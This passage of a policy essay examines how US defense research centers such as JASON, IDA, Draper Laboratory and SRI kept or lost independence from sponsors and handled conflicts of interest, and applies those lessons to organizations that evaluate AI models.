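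Congress also defended JASON. At the end of 2019 it directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with the group, expecting a different office to manage it. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the next budget, so the House added $3 million for its overheads (Federation of American Scientists, 2020). In early 2021 MITRE won a new umbrella contract worth up to $47 million. By March 2026 agencies had used 98 percent of that, according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts.

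Congress had a practical reason to care, because JASON had reviewed the nuclear weapons laboratories so often that Congress sometimes refused to renew a program's funding until the group had looked at it. Agencies had also lost programs they wanted because of JASON's findings. The Pentagon canceled an Army project for an electrically powered gun after JASON found it could not practically be made small enough for a tank, and another study helped to stop a new nuclear warhead that the George W. Bush administration was pushing. This supports Guston's argument that answering to a second party can keep an organization stable. Congress paid little of JASON's income directly, but it relied on the work and could overrule the department that did pay.

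Self-selection also helped because the government could not replace JASON's members one at a time and could only drop the whole group, which people noticed. Advisers appointed by officials are easier to remove. The Trump administration has dismissed hundreds of outside science advisers, according to *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026). Officials can also fill a panel with people who agree with them. In November 2026 three watchdog groups sued over a Pentagon panel on future warfare, and they object to defense industry executives shaping military priorities, according to *Lawsuit says Pentagon's future warfare panel lacks transparency and balance* (Terrill, 2026). They also accuse officials of stacking the panel with contractors and people who share the officials' views, according to Law360's *Nonprofits Say Pentagon Group Flouts Transparency Law*.

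JASON's position is again uncertain. It has about 70 members, more than in 2002, but its umbrella contract was due to stop taking orders on August 27, 2026. In May the Pentagon asked which federally funded or university-affiliated research centers might want to run the group next. HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete* records that the Pentagon planned to limit the competition to such centers because it needed unbiased research. No successor contract was publicly known by early December. An order from March 2026, worth up to $7 million, still pays for managing the group until the end of February 2027.

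### Posts on both sides at the Institute for Defense Analyses

Who controls the findings can become unclear when client and researchers share an office, a review process or a boss. The Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group (WSEG) began in 1947 as a way to judge the rival claims of the Army, Navy and Air Force about their weapons. Because WSEG performed poorly and struggled to recruit good scientists, the Defense Secretary's office created the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in 1956, a nonprofit whose evaluation division would do the technical work.

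The military group, WSEG, assigned the studies, arranged access to information and supplied officers to help. Its board reviewed the finished work, and the group then arranged to have it distributed and published. The director of IDA's evaluation division was also WSEG's director of research, so the same person could request a study as a client and answer for it as a contractor. The Office of Technology Assessment writes that this led to confusion over whether IDA or the government was responsible for the results, and Congressman Chester Holifield investigated.

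Late in 1962 the Defense Department and IDA separated the two bodies. Nobody would hold a post in both, and the military group's review board would stay out of IDA's daily work. Many officers strongly objected that the change ended military control over the group's studies and reports, and would make the work less responsive to real needs and to security requirements. They also feared losing influence to civilian experts.

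The officers' argument was partly self-interested, but it deserved an answer. A researcher who never talks to the people who use a weapon can easily study the wrong problem. CNA's analysts went to sea with the fleet, and according to the center's history, much of their best work came from that closeness. The history also includes a story from the mid-1970s, in which Admiral Isaac Kidd asked an analyst, Larry Cohan, in front of a senator how many of 40 Soviet missiles would hit their carrier. Cohan refused to give a number he had not worked out. Kidd was furious, but a few months later he asked for Cohan to work for him at the Pentagon. If the story is accurate, an analyst can live among clients and still decide what to report as a finding.

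But Cohan worked for the center, and Kidd could not order him to sign anything. The combined post at IDA was more dangerous because it removed the point where researchers could disagree with the client. If the same person runs both offices, nobody is there to refuse a change to a report, and no record shows that someone asked for one.

The objections led to a revised decision that gave the military group back some control over IDA's division, though the division still moved out of the Pentagon. The Office of Technology Assessment does not specify which powers the officers regained, so the result is hard to judge. The reformers evidently had to give up some control over the work to get a separate building. Physical distance is easy to check and requires little of a client. Control over reports matters more to both sides, and the officers had enough influence to win some of it back.

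An agency that places staff inside an AI safety organization, or borrows its experts, could unintentionally create the same confusion. The simplest rule is that nobody who orders, accepts or pays for an evaluation may approve its conclusions. Officials can still propose factual corrections, as long as the researchers decide whether to accept them and keep a record.

### Who may read the findings

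Researchers can control what a report says and still have no right to share it. For decades, agencies and their research centers decided case by case who could read a study. In 1984, the government adopted a common definition of a federally funded research center. It requires a center to disclose its affairs to its main sponsor but does not mention a right to publish.

JASON is in a weak position on publication. In 2011, between half and three-quarters of its studies were classified. Agencies may also withhold unclassified reports that form part of their internal deliberations. The Department of Agriculture refused a request for an unclassified JASON report on measuring crop production on these grounds. Crop measurement has little military sensitivity, so the refusal suggests that an agency needs little justification to keep outside advice private.

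A dispute in 2026 had much higher stakes. NNSA is spending billions of dollars to resume making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and often cites the aging of existing pits to justify this. Congress required JASON to study that aging. JASON finished in March, and its unclassified summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found that the plutonium appeared to be aging slowly and that the problems so far did not call current weapons performance into question. A notice on the first page limited distribution to NNSA and its contractors.

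The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that had criticized the pit program, requested the summary under freedom of information law. NNSA sent a copy with all the findings blacked out. The group made the redacted pages public on July 15 and noted that NNSA had released unclassified summaries of two earlier JASON studies on the subject (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). NNSA released the text on August 7. It still withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026).

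The summary also recommended establishing the capability to produce pits in case aging caused problems later. By withholding the summary, NNSA hid this support for its program as well as the finding that weakened the case for hurrying, which is a reason to doubt that it was only suppressing criticism. Still, the public had no access to either conclusion for months while Congress was deciding how much to spend on the program.

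In 2019, the year NNSA rescued JASON, a two-page JASON assessment called for the country to resume plutonium pit production "expeditiously". NNSA then used the assessment to help justify its plans. The timing looks suspicious, but JASON's more detailed 2026 summary, written when it again had a Pentagon contract, also favored having the capability to make pits. The episode is weak evidence of capture, but it shows that when an organization lets one client rescue it, even an honest finding in that client's favor looks doubtful.

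### What to put in the contract

JASON's control of its membership held up better than CNA's reserved budget or IDA's control of its reports, perhaps because everyone could see when a client broke the rule. To override it, DARPA had to name three people and then cancel a contract. A client can take control of an organization's questions much more gradually, through a series of reasonable requests, none of which seems worth contesting. An AI safety organization could set a similarly clear rule by keeping the sole right to hire its staff and assign them to projects. An agency could still keep out a critic by refusing a clearance, so the contract should require the agency to give the organization's board a reason for any refusal, as far as the law allows.

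A reserved research budget works best if it does not shrink with the contract. Under a hypothetical $2 million testing contract, CNA's 23 percent share would give the organization $460,000 for its own questions. If the agency halved the contract after an unwelcome finding, that budget would fall to $230,000 just when the organization most needed to follow up. Donors could supply the $460,000 separately, but staff could use the agency's data for that work only if the organization negotiated permission in the contract.

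The plutonium case suggests that the organization should ask for a short unclassified summary with a fixed release date. The agency could remove specific passages if it identified them and gave its reasons in writing, but it could not withhold the whole summary by doing nothing. The organization should also be free to list the title, date and client of each study. The Union of Concerned Scientists knew what to request partly because Congress had ordered the study in public. Without such a list, few people would know to ask for a private evaluation of an AI model.

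A second reader inside government would help where the public cannot see the results. The contract could require that every evaluation go to a cleared congressional committee or inspector general as well as to the office that ordered it. The agency would have good reason to resist, because its programs would be exposed to people who can cut them. It could also lose some candid advice, since an official who expects every doubt to reach Congress may prefer not to commission the study. Delaying the second reader's copy by a few months would give the agency time to fix the problem first.

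## Separating defense work from a parent organization

Another safeguard is to put the defense work in a separate organization, as CAIS did when it founded the Frontier Security Institute as an affiliate. Since the 1940s, parent organizations have separated from their defense work for two different reasons. Manufacturers lost research groups because the Air Force and rival companies did not trust advice from a seller. Universities gave up laboratories because students and professors did not want their university to design weapons. Separation protected the client in the first case and the parent in the second, but it did little in either case to limit the defense work itself.

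### What a separation protects

A complete separation gives the new organization its own board, budget, staff and name.

| Separate | How it protects the client | How it protects the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Board | The parent's directors cannot steer advice toward their own interests | The parent's directors do not have to weigh the client's wishes |
| Budget | The parent cannot punish a finding by cutting the money | Losing the client does not cost the parent's staff their jobs |
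| Staff | People who see secret plans do not work for a company that could profit from them | Urgent requests do not pull researchers off the parent's own work |
| Name | Readers do not mistake the advice for the parent's opinion | The public does not blame the parent for the work |

Each of these protections reduces the parent's control. A parent cannot stop a project it considers wrong if it appoints none of the directors, or threaten to withdraw funding it doesn't provide. Many separations are partial. An affiliate may have its own name and directors but depend on the parent's money, in which case it is independent only as long as the parent allows.

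### Advisers owned by manufacturers

The Air Force set up RAND inside Douglas Aircraft in 1946 because an existing company could get the project started quickly. RAND was advising on future weapons from within a company that hoped to build them, which made rival manufacturers suspicious. Douglas was unhappy too, because it believed the Air Force was giving contracts to its competitors to look fair. *The Rise of Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (Dale and Moy, 2000) adds that the Air Force thought Douglas was neglecting RAND and making too much profit from it. In 1948 RAND became a nonprofit with about 300 employees and initial money from the Ford Foundation.

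Separating the work within the company did not solve this problem for Melpar, which sold test equipment to the Defense Department. In 1957 the Air Force hired Melpar to run an analysis office for the staff who judged whether new weapons were feasible. Melpar tried to keep the analysts physically and organizationally separate from the rest of the company, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1958 RAND helped set up a nonprofit, Analytic Services (ANSER), with the same analysts at its core.

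The largest of these conflicts involved the first intercontinental missiles. In 1954 the Air Force hired the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge to oversee the companies building them. The firm could see those companies' confidential data, so the Air Force barred it from making missile hardware. But the ban didn't cover its financial backer, Thompson Products, which made missile parts. When the two merged in 1958 to form TRW, competing contractors objected. A House subcommittee recommended turning TRW's missile laboratory into a nonprofit, but TRW refused to give it up. In June 1960 the Air Force founded the Aerospace Corporation to take over the work. Aerospace had more than 1,700 employees within six months, and three-quarters of its staff came from TRW's laboratory.

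Much the same people went on doing much the same work for a different owner. This removed the conflict, which came from TRW's interest in selling missile parts, but it did not make Aerospace independent of the Air Force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Nonprofits'* (1961) printed a new Air Force policy for Aerospace, RAND, ANSER and two other nonprofits that the Air Force sponsored. They would have to consult the Air Force before working for anyone else and open their business affairs to its scrutiny. The Air Force also wanted their boards to let its Secretary decide who would get their assets if they closed. It said these terms were compatible with independence on technical matters, though some of the five thought the policy too severe. Once the manufacturers were no longer involved, no other party had power over these organizations comparable to the Air Force's. RAND's budget fight over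 the B-70 came in the same year.

### MIT keeps one laboratory and gives up another

In 1969 MIT ran two large defense laboratories. Lincoln Laboratory did research on radar and air defense. In 1958 MIT had declined to put a new air defense system into operation because it considered that work outside Lincoln's scientific mission, so the Air Force created MITRE to do it. The Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems, including those for the Apollo moon landings and the Navy's submarine-launched nuclear missiles. It had more than 2,000 employees, half of whom worked on NASA contracts.

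On March 4, 1969, students and professors at MIT stopped their research to protest military work on campus. Activists focused on the Navy's Poseidon missile, which could carry several warheads to separate targets. They feared it would speed up the arms race. In April they demanded that MIT suspend all weapons research. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, refused but appointed a panel of students, faculty and laboratory staff under William Pounds, dean of the management school.

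The fullest account is the laboratory's own anniversary history, *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998). Hoag had represented the laboratory on the panel, and O'Connor later helped to plan its separation. Even so, *Draper at 25* reports that many of the activists wanted MIT to keep its laboratories and change the work done there.

The panel largely agreed. It assumed MIT would keep both laboratories, and recommended a better balance of research, less secrecy and a standing committee to advise on reducing weapons work. That October, MIT's executive committee went further and ruled out new obligations to design or develop systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons". It let other research with defense uses continue.

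Charles Stark Draper, who had founded the Instrumentation Laboratory, opposed the new policy, though he did not object to a new laboratory for urban problems. According to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969), he asked "why tear down what we've already built up?" and expected some researchers to leave for better-funded work. Later that month, more than 95 percent of the faculty voted to keep MIT's ties to the laboratories provisionally, on the condition that the laboratories look for civilian research funding (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). Johnson warned that MIT might have to cut the ties if it could not find enough money.

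Johnson gave the laboratories the 1969–70 academic year to show that they could keep their sponsors under the executive committee's policy. A committee nicknamed the "Morals Committee" and led by the chemist John Sheehan reviewed every research proposal. The Instrumentation Laboratory was preparing to design the guidance system for Trident I, the Navy's next nuclear missile. The laboratory considered the project key to its future, but MIT delayed the proposal because it doubted that the work met the new standard.

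In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln complied with the policy and that the Instrumentation Laboratory, which MIT had renamed after Draper, did not. MIT would therefore keep Lincoln. In The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*, MIT vice president Albert Hill called Lincoln's research "not so close to the hardware."

Draper Laboratory's separation took three years. It first became a division of MIT with its own board, chaired by Hill, that reported to Johnson and the executive committee. Hill's task force considered selling the laboratory to its employees or to a defense contractor, but chose to make it an independent nonprofit, which it became on July 1, 1973. Employees kept their benefits and could still use MIT's libraries and gyms. The government transferred all of the laboratory's contracts to the nonprofit. Its first president, Robert Duffy, was an Air Force general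 who had managed missile guidance programs. John Foster, the Pentagon research director who had helped arrange the separation, later joined the board. Draper therefore left a university that was uneasy about weapons and gained leaders who had been its clients.

### Stanford lets its institute buy itself

Stanford University founded the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in 1946 to do research for industry in the western United States. Industry did not pay enough, so SRI turned to government contracts. INFORMS's *A History of Stanford Research Institute* records that this angered Stanford's president, Donald Tresidder, who feared that relying on such work would limit academic freedom. A later director pursued military contracts aggressively. Leslie's *The Cold War and American Science* (1993) reports that by 1965 government work supplied 82 percent of SRI's revenue, and that 78 percent of this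 work was military. Military work therefore supplied about 64 percent of SRI's revenue. Its projects included research on chemical weapons and on the surveillance of insurgents in Thailand.

After student protests, Stanford appointed a committee of faculty and students in October 1968 to study its relationship with SRI. Most members wanted to sell the institute to itself, with binding restrictions on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other research they considered morally offensive. Some preferred to get the best price and spend the money on something good. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control and redirect the work. SRI's employees had little sympathy for any restrictions, and many wanted to leave the university altogether.

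In May 1969, Stanford's trustees voted to separate SRI from the university without restrictions and only hoped that it would do more for society. They argued that special restraints would cripple a first-rate research institute. Under the terms they announced in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1 percent of its gross revenue, up to a total of $25 million. Annual payments based on SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million would take about 43 years to reach that limit. Stanford gave up control over the defense work but kept a small financial interest in it, because it would receive its money sooner if SRI grew.

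Stanford was also ending classified research on campus, after students occupied an electronics laboratory for nine days. Another campus laboratory closed, and 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 in contracts. The ban moved defense work from the campus to an institute that Stanford was about to separate from.

Stanford and SRI also continued to share equipment. A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive*, a collection kept by former activists, includes a July 1970 order from SRI to close its account at Stanford's computer center, effective February 9, 1971. On February 8, activists published a letter alleging that SRI had used the center for war research.

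### Fewer universities in charge

In the fall of 1967, the radical group Students for a Democratic Society began protests at Princeton to end the university's ties with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA). Mathematicians at IDA's research division in the town supported the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. IDA also became an issue in the student revolt at Columbia. The protests did no evident lasting harm to IDA's defense business, since it had about 800 employees and $108 million of Pentagon work in fiscal 1994.

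In June 1968, universities ran 10 of the 16 Defense Department research centers. By fiscal 1995 they ran 2 of 10, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the decline partly to universities' belief that secret information does not belong in a place of open inquiry. Campus protests were another cause.

Universities withdrew from defense research less than these numbers suggest. In the 1970s the Pentagon removed several university laboratories from its list of centers, including the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, but kept hiring them. The Army Mathematics Center at the University of Wisconsin also came off the list after a bomb killed a researcher there in 1970, but the Army kept supporting it. SRI was never on the list.

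### The defense work after separation

Draper Laboratory resumed missile work in 1971, when the Navy gave it responsibility for Trident I's guidance system. The laboratory was still legally part of MIT, and would be for two more years, which suggests that the restraint ended once MIT had decided to divest the laboratory. Draper later worked on the Air Force's MX missile and on Trident II. Wiltshire reported in *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* that the laboratory's annual report for 1979 described guidance for strategic systems as its "principal endeavor". Ten years earlier, half its employees had worked for NASA. The end of the Apollo program explains some of that shift, but MIT's hope of moving the laboratory toward civilian research had plainly failed.

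After SRI separated from Stanford, its military research centers continued through the 1980s. Government Contracts Won's *SRI International*, a page in a commercial database, lists $1.95 billion in defense contracts from 2000 to 2020, or about $93 million a year. SRI had $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, and consumer prices rose roughly sixfold between then and 2010. If the figures are comparable, SRI's defense business in 2000–2020 was smaller in real terms than before the separation.

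Lincoln is a useful comparison because MIT kept it. Lincoln did $275 million of work for the Defense Department in fiscal 1994, and its budget had reached $1 billion by 2024, according to *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Keeping the laboratory did not shrink its defense work, but MIT separated it from campus by location and policy. Lincoln is on an Air Force base outside the city, and MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002) notes that university policy treated classified research there differently from classified research on campus.

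MIT lost its authority over Draper but kept many of its connections. In 1979 a third of Draper's directors had ties to MIT, and more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research there in a year. In its catalogue, MIT told students about "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while Draper's annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles. MIT could no longer review Draper's projects, but its students still worked on them. Stanford lost authority over SRI just as completely. *Planning for research freedom at SRI* (Cook, 1980) describes a board that chose its own successors and an institute that had no endowment and depended on client contracts. The separation left SRI more exposed to those clients.

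### Whether the universities gave up a real restraint

The case against separation is that it lets a parent organization keep a clean record by giving up its power to object. The best evidence that this power could matter is MIT's year of review, when a committee with a written rule held up a major missile proposal. No comparable body reviewed proposals at Draper after 1973. MIT no longer designed missile guidance, but the same engineers still did so in the same city, and fewer people who disliked the work had a say in it.

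Stanford and MIT had hardly used their power over SRI and the Instrumentation Laboratory. Bauer and Cleaver, two students on the Stanford committee, pointed out in their dissenting report of 1969 that the trustees could elect SRI's directors every year and dissolve the institute whenever they liked. Yet SRI's military work grew for two decades. Leading industrialists sat on both boards, so the trustees had little reason to resist. SRI's staff could not rely on the university for protection either. According to a Look magazine story recounted in an editor's note to the report, SRI fired a young physicist after he contradicted its president at a meeting, saying that SRI had pressured him into chemical warfare research. MIT had likewise overseen the Instrumentation Laboratory while it designed guidance for the Polaris and Poseidon missiles.

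The reply is right about the years before 1969, but it proves less than it seems to. Bauer and Cleaver knew that the trustees had been passive, and they wanted to give the power to the wider university community, which nobody tried. MIT and Stanford gave up their authority within about a year of students and faculty demanding that they use it. A power that a parent rarely uses can still be valuable in a crisis, as long as the parent doesn't respond by giving it up.

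The universities could do only so much with their authority because their laboratories earned their own income from the Pentagon, and neither university had enough civilian money to replace it. If MIT had kept Draper and enforced its rule, the Navy might have hired another designer, and many of the engineers might have followed the work. MIT would then have restrained its own laboratory without reducing the number of missiles. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the parent wants to keep its own work consistent with its purpose or to change what the armed forces do.

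### A defense affiliate for an AI safety nonprofit

An AI company that sells models and also evaluates AI systems for the Pentagon would be in TRW's position. Melpar's experience suggests that rivals would not trust the company to keep the two businesses separate internally, so putting the evaluation work under a separate owner would be the better remedy. A nonprofit with no products to sell is more like MIT or Stanford. A separate affiliate can protect the nonprofit's reputation and its researchers' time, but the affiliate will drift as easily as any other defense contractor unless the nonprofit keeps some power over it.

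CAIS funds FSI, which gives it an advantage the universities lacked. Its influence will shrink if FSI finds other money, so it should settle the limits before FSI signs its first defense contract. SRI's staff fought restrictions that threatened existing projects, but an affiliate with no contracts has much less reason to resist.

The parent could require its consent for any change in the affiliate's purpose and exclude certain kinds of work in advance, as MIT did with operational weapons. Neither power would let it alter the affiliate's findings. A small committee would have to apply the exclusions to each proposal and publish its decisions where secrecy allows. A defense client might still worry that the parent can block projects, but it would have more reason to worry if the parent could edit reports, so the affiliate's charter should explicitly forbid that.

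Board appointments matter as much as these powers. Draper's example suggests that a defense affiliate will naturally recruit people its clients know and trust. The parent could reserve some seats for AI safety researchers who have no defense income, and let them see the proposals the committee reviews.

The parent should also decide in advance what happens if the affiliate leaves. The Air Force saw the value of planning for this when it sought control over its nonprofits' assets. An AI safety parent could require a departing affiliate to stop mentioning the parent in its publicity and to return unspent donations for safety research. Stanford accepted a share of its affiliate's revenue, but an AI safety parent should not, because it would then profit from the growth it is supposed to watch.

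Donors need combined figures for CAIS and FSI. If CAIS moved its deterrence work to FSI, its agenda would look more focused on safety even though the same people were doing the same research. Stanford's campus similarly looked less involved in defense work after 25 of its researchers took their contracts to SRI.

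## Conflict-of-interest rules and their enforcement

A defense affiliate with its own board and budget can still give biased advice if its directors have a stake in the companies it assesses, or if it hopes to sell something itself. The US government has tried to prevent this at its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) since the 1960s, but its rules cover the centers' own business interests more thoroughly than those of the people who run them. In 2006 the president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) came under investigation because he was a director of a company that supplied parts for a fighter aircraft his staff had studied, although he had disclosed the post every year.

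### The bargain behind a federal research center

An FFRDC gets access that ordinary contractors do not. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the government's purchasing rules (the Federal Acquisition Regulation), gives a center access to sensitive data from the government and its suppliers, and to government employees and installations. Agencies can also award FFRDC contracts without competition. In return, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the centers agree not to make a profit, compete for federal work, serve commercial clients or manufacture products. These restrictions make the access possible, because few companies would show their designs to an adviser that might build a rival product.

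Each restriction prevents one conflict of interest but leaves a related one open.

| Restriction | Conflict it prevents | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| No profit | Shareholders press for more business | Managers can still benefit from fees and growth |
| No competing for federal work | The center uses rivals' secrets to win contracts | Other divisions of its parent may compete |
| No commercial clients | A company pays for favorable advice | The parent may serve companies through another division |
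| No manufacturing | The center recommends weapons it would build | Its directors may have a stake in the manufacturer |

The ban on profit, for example, still allowed contract fees, which GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) compares to a company's profit. Defense auditors reviewed MITRE's spending from its 1993 fees and concluded that only 11 percent of it was ordinary and necessary for running the center. MITRE had used fees for lavish entertainment and its officers' personal expenses. An AI safety organization that builds a reserve from such fees should therefore have a rule on what the money may buy.

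Congress's ceiling on the centers' total funding is also part of the arrangement. The government usually buys the cheapest option that meets a minimum quality. With the centers it seeks the highest quality, so it needs another limit on cost. In the mid-1990s Congress set the ceiling each year below what agencies wanted to spend, and a Pentagon research office divided the total among the centers. A center with more requests than it could accept could risk annoying one program office, but it had much more to fear from its sponsor, because other defense offices needed the sponsor's agreement to give it work.

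### From the Bell Report to the current regulation

In 1961 President Kennedy appointed a committee under his budget director, David Bell, to examine the government's use of contractors. Its April 1962 report was mainly about contracting and federal pay, and discussed the research centers only briefly. But the committee noted that the centers' boards often included people from universities and companies that did federal research. It wanted knowledgeable people in charge, but saw that these overlapping directorships could harm the public interest. It concluded that trustees should follow the spirit of a new policy for government consultants, who had to disclose their private interests and give no advice on matters that affected them. Staying out of such matters is now usually called recusal.

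For the next two decades, each agency regulated its own centers. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy published the first government-wide policy in 1984. An older text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Research and Development Contracting* states that it implements this policy. The regulation requires a center to be free of organizational conflicts of interest, which arise when an organization's other business could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. The section on FFRDCs does not mention personal conflicts, such as an executive's shares in a supplier.

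Each center has a sponsoring agreement with its agency. The agreement, or the agency's own policies, must state the center's purpose, ban it from competing for federal contracts, and specify whether it may work for anyone else. The parties must also settle what happens to the center's reserves and other assets if the relationship ends. The agency must review the agreement within five years.

In that review, the sponsor asks whether it still needs the center and whether someone else could do the work. It also assesses the center's objectivity, independence, speed of response and familiarity with the sponsor's needs. The head of the agency then decides whether to continue the sponsorship. The sponsor therefore judges the independence of its own adviser, and an official annoyed by a center's findings could mark it down for misunderstanding the agency's needs.

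### What reviewers found in 1995 and 1996

Thirty years after the Bell Report, the boards of the Pentagon's centers overlapped conspicuously with the defense industry. In a 1995 review, GAO counted 141 trustees at the centers in fiscal 1993, with ties to 447 companies. Fifty-one of their company affiliations were with the department's 100 largest contractors. Twenty-one trustees were retired admirals or generals, and 16 sat on the boards of two or more centers. These ties made it likely that some trustees would regularly have to withdraw from decisions. They do not prove bias, and a board without them might know too little about weapons to supervise the work.

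In 1991, Congress barred a center's trustees from also serving on the board of a for-profit defense contractor unless the center had a conflict-of-interest policy that the Defense Department had approved. The department left approval to each center's sponsor and set no common standard, so the rules varied. CNA, the Navy's center, required its trustees and senior managers to file yearly statements of outside interests, and it could fire employees who failed to report a conflict. MITRE promised in its agreement to avoid putting staff in a position of conflict, but the agreement lacked these controls.

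The department's inspector general found in 1994 that every trustee had disclosed their affiliations to the centers, as the policies required. However, the contracting officers for 9 of the 10 centers did not personally know what those affiliations were.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, was more reassuring. Its 1995 task force concluded that the department still needed the centers, largely because their work was objective. It argued that shareholders could not influence the centers' advice because nonprofits and universities ran them. But it also found significant mistrust of how the department used the centers, and recommended an independent panel to review them, which the department set up later that year. In 1993, 13 of the centers' trustees were members of the board, 21 percent of its membership, so an outsider could doubt the board's neutrality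 even if none of them served on the task force.

The task force also thought some of the centers' work did not need their special status, and the department told sponsors to find this work and move it elsewhere. The sponsors GAO interviewed had identified little or none, though the department later reported about $43 million of it, or 4 percent of the centers' planned funding for 1996. Sponsors had little reason to look hard, since about 30 percent of the officials who ordered work said in an inspector general's survey that speed and ease had influenced their choice of a center.

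### The F-22 studies at IDA

Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, joined IDA in October 2002 and became its president in November 2003. IDA had stopped sharing posts with its military client four decades earlier, but Blair was a director of two companies that supplied parts for the Air Force's F-22 fighter. EDO made missile launchers for the plane, and Tyco made small electronic parts. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Alleged Conflict of Interest* (2006) reconstructs what he disclosed and what he did.

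Blair listed both directorships on IDA's disclosure forms every year from 2003 to 2006. Before he became president, he discussed EDO with the trustees' search committee, and they agreed that he would withdraw from studies involving EDO matters. He gave up a third post, on an advisory committee at the weapons maker Raytheon, because its business overlapped with too much of IDA's work.

In September 2004, on instructions from Congress, the Pentagon asked IDA for an independent estimate of the F-22's cost. Blair considered withdrawing and decided, without consulting anyone at IDA, that he did not need to. He reasoned that the estimate was only one of many factors in how many aircraft the Air Force bought, and that the study would not examine EDO separately. He also thought that, as IDA's president, he was responsible for the quality of a study Congress had requested. He joined the senior review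 group, which discussed the study's assumptions and findings at three meetings with a quality panel.

Blair's conflict was small, as his arguments suggested. EDO's share of the F-22 program was less than 0.5 percent, and the program supplied less than 3 percent of EDO's sales. But IDA's rules made no exception for small conflicts. They classed any directorship as a significant affiliation. Regular employees were generally not allowed to have such affiliations, and staff had to withdraw from work that related to one "in any way." Blair did recognize a more direct conflict in December 2005, when he withdrew from a study of equipment for jamming roadside bombs because EDO and a Tyco subsidiary both made such equipment.

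IDA began a second F-22 study in January 2006. The Pentagon wanted to know whether it would save money by buying 60 aircraft under one three-year contract instead of annual contracts. IDA delivered its analysis in May, and the Air Force told Congress to expect savings of about $225 million. Blair signed the order for the study, received progress reports and read the result, but took no part in the analysis.

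The inspector general concluded that Blair broke IDA's rules by failing to withdraw from all its F-22 work, but that this did not affect either study. Six analysts who worked on both studies testified that he gave them no substantive guidance. They described his remarks at the start of the cost study as "booster-ish." They said that neither he nor anyone else had changed the numbers in the second report.

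Their testimony is good evidence that Blair gave no instructions, but weaker evidence that his position had no influence, because analysts may avoid a result that would displease their president without being asked. EDO's small stake makes it unlikely that they did so in this case.

### Disclosure without enforcement

IDA's general counsel described its system as "mandatory self-disclosure." Early each year she collected the trustees' forms and sent a summary to the board chairman and to Blair, the president, whose own conflicts were on the list. The rules told officers with no director above them to take a possible conflict to the vice president for finance and administration. The general counsel also held that job, in an organization that Blair ran. She testified that it would have been appropriate for him to refer his conflicts to the board, but nobody required him to. The inspector general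 found that IDA's oversight was too weak to notice or correct his failure to withdraw.

IDA had all the information it needed about EDO but no effective way to check its president's interests against its studies. The 1994 review had found much the same weakness among the contracting officers. Tyco was harder to spot, since the F-22 had roughly 1,000 contractors and subcontractors. Blair testified that he had not known Tyco was one of them until he asked the company in 2006. He then checked IDA's current studies and withdrew from two more that could affect Tyco. That check was sensible, but he made it only after a newspaper had reported his ties to EDO.

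Before every evaluation, a staff member at an AI safety organization could check whether any staff or directors have disclosed interests in the model's developer or in the developer's main investors and suppliers. Someone other than the person with the conflict would then decide whether that person must withdraw. If the conflict involves the head of the organization, the chair of the board should decide. The decision should be recorded in the project's file.

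Recusal works badly when a conflict affects most of the organization's work. A director with shares in a company that supplies chips to most AI developers would have to stay out of nearly every evaluation. Selling the shares would be better, just as Blair was right to leave Raytheon instead of withdrawing from one study after another.

### Lost credibility without proven bias

The Washington Post reported Blair's ties to EDO on July 25, 2006, the day a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the F-22 purchase. According to the article, Blair said he had been heavily involved in the second study as chairman of its review committee, and that IDA had no conflict policy for its officers. Both statements were false, and he later explained that he had confused the two studies and misremembered his role. Senators John Warner, Carl Levin and John McCain asked for an investigation. Blair gave away his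 EDO shares in August and resigned from IDA in September, more than two months before the inspector general reported that his conduct had had no effect.

The doubts mattered because the Air Force needed Congress to believe IDA. By law, a contract covering several years had to meet six conditions, the first being that it would save a substantial amount. The Air Force would normally have done the savings analysis itself, but it had little time, and IDA had recent data from the cost study. The Air Force relied entirely on IDA's work for this condition, so it had no second analysis to offer anyone who distrusted IDA. It sent its justification to Congress the day after IDA finished.

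Blair stayed out of the second analysis, but a critic could still connect the savings estimate to his place on the first study's review group, because IDA's analysts built the second study on data and models from the first. They said they could not have finished it in four months otherwise. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the estimate could still be credible as analysis, but the process behind it no longer looked fair.

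IDA would have lost very little if Blair had withdrawn from the cost study. His meetings on it lasted a few hours each, and the analysts remembered no substantive contribution from him. A small AI evaluator has more to lose from such withdrawals, because some of the people who best understand a model may have worked for its developer and still own shares. The evaluator could let these experts answer factual questions in writing, so that readers can see what they contributed, but keep them out of decisions about the tests and conclusions.

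### Dependence on the sponsor

The Pentagon decided to buy the F-22s under a multiyear contract before it asked IDA whether that would save money. It formalized the decision on December 20, 2005, and ordered the study on January 26, 2006. Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne told senators that the Air Force "did not rely on the IDA report to make a commitment." The Air Force did, however, need the report to satisfy the law. A finding of no substantial savings would have undermined a purchase that IDA's sponsor had already put in the budget.

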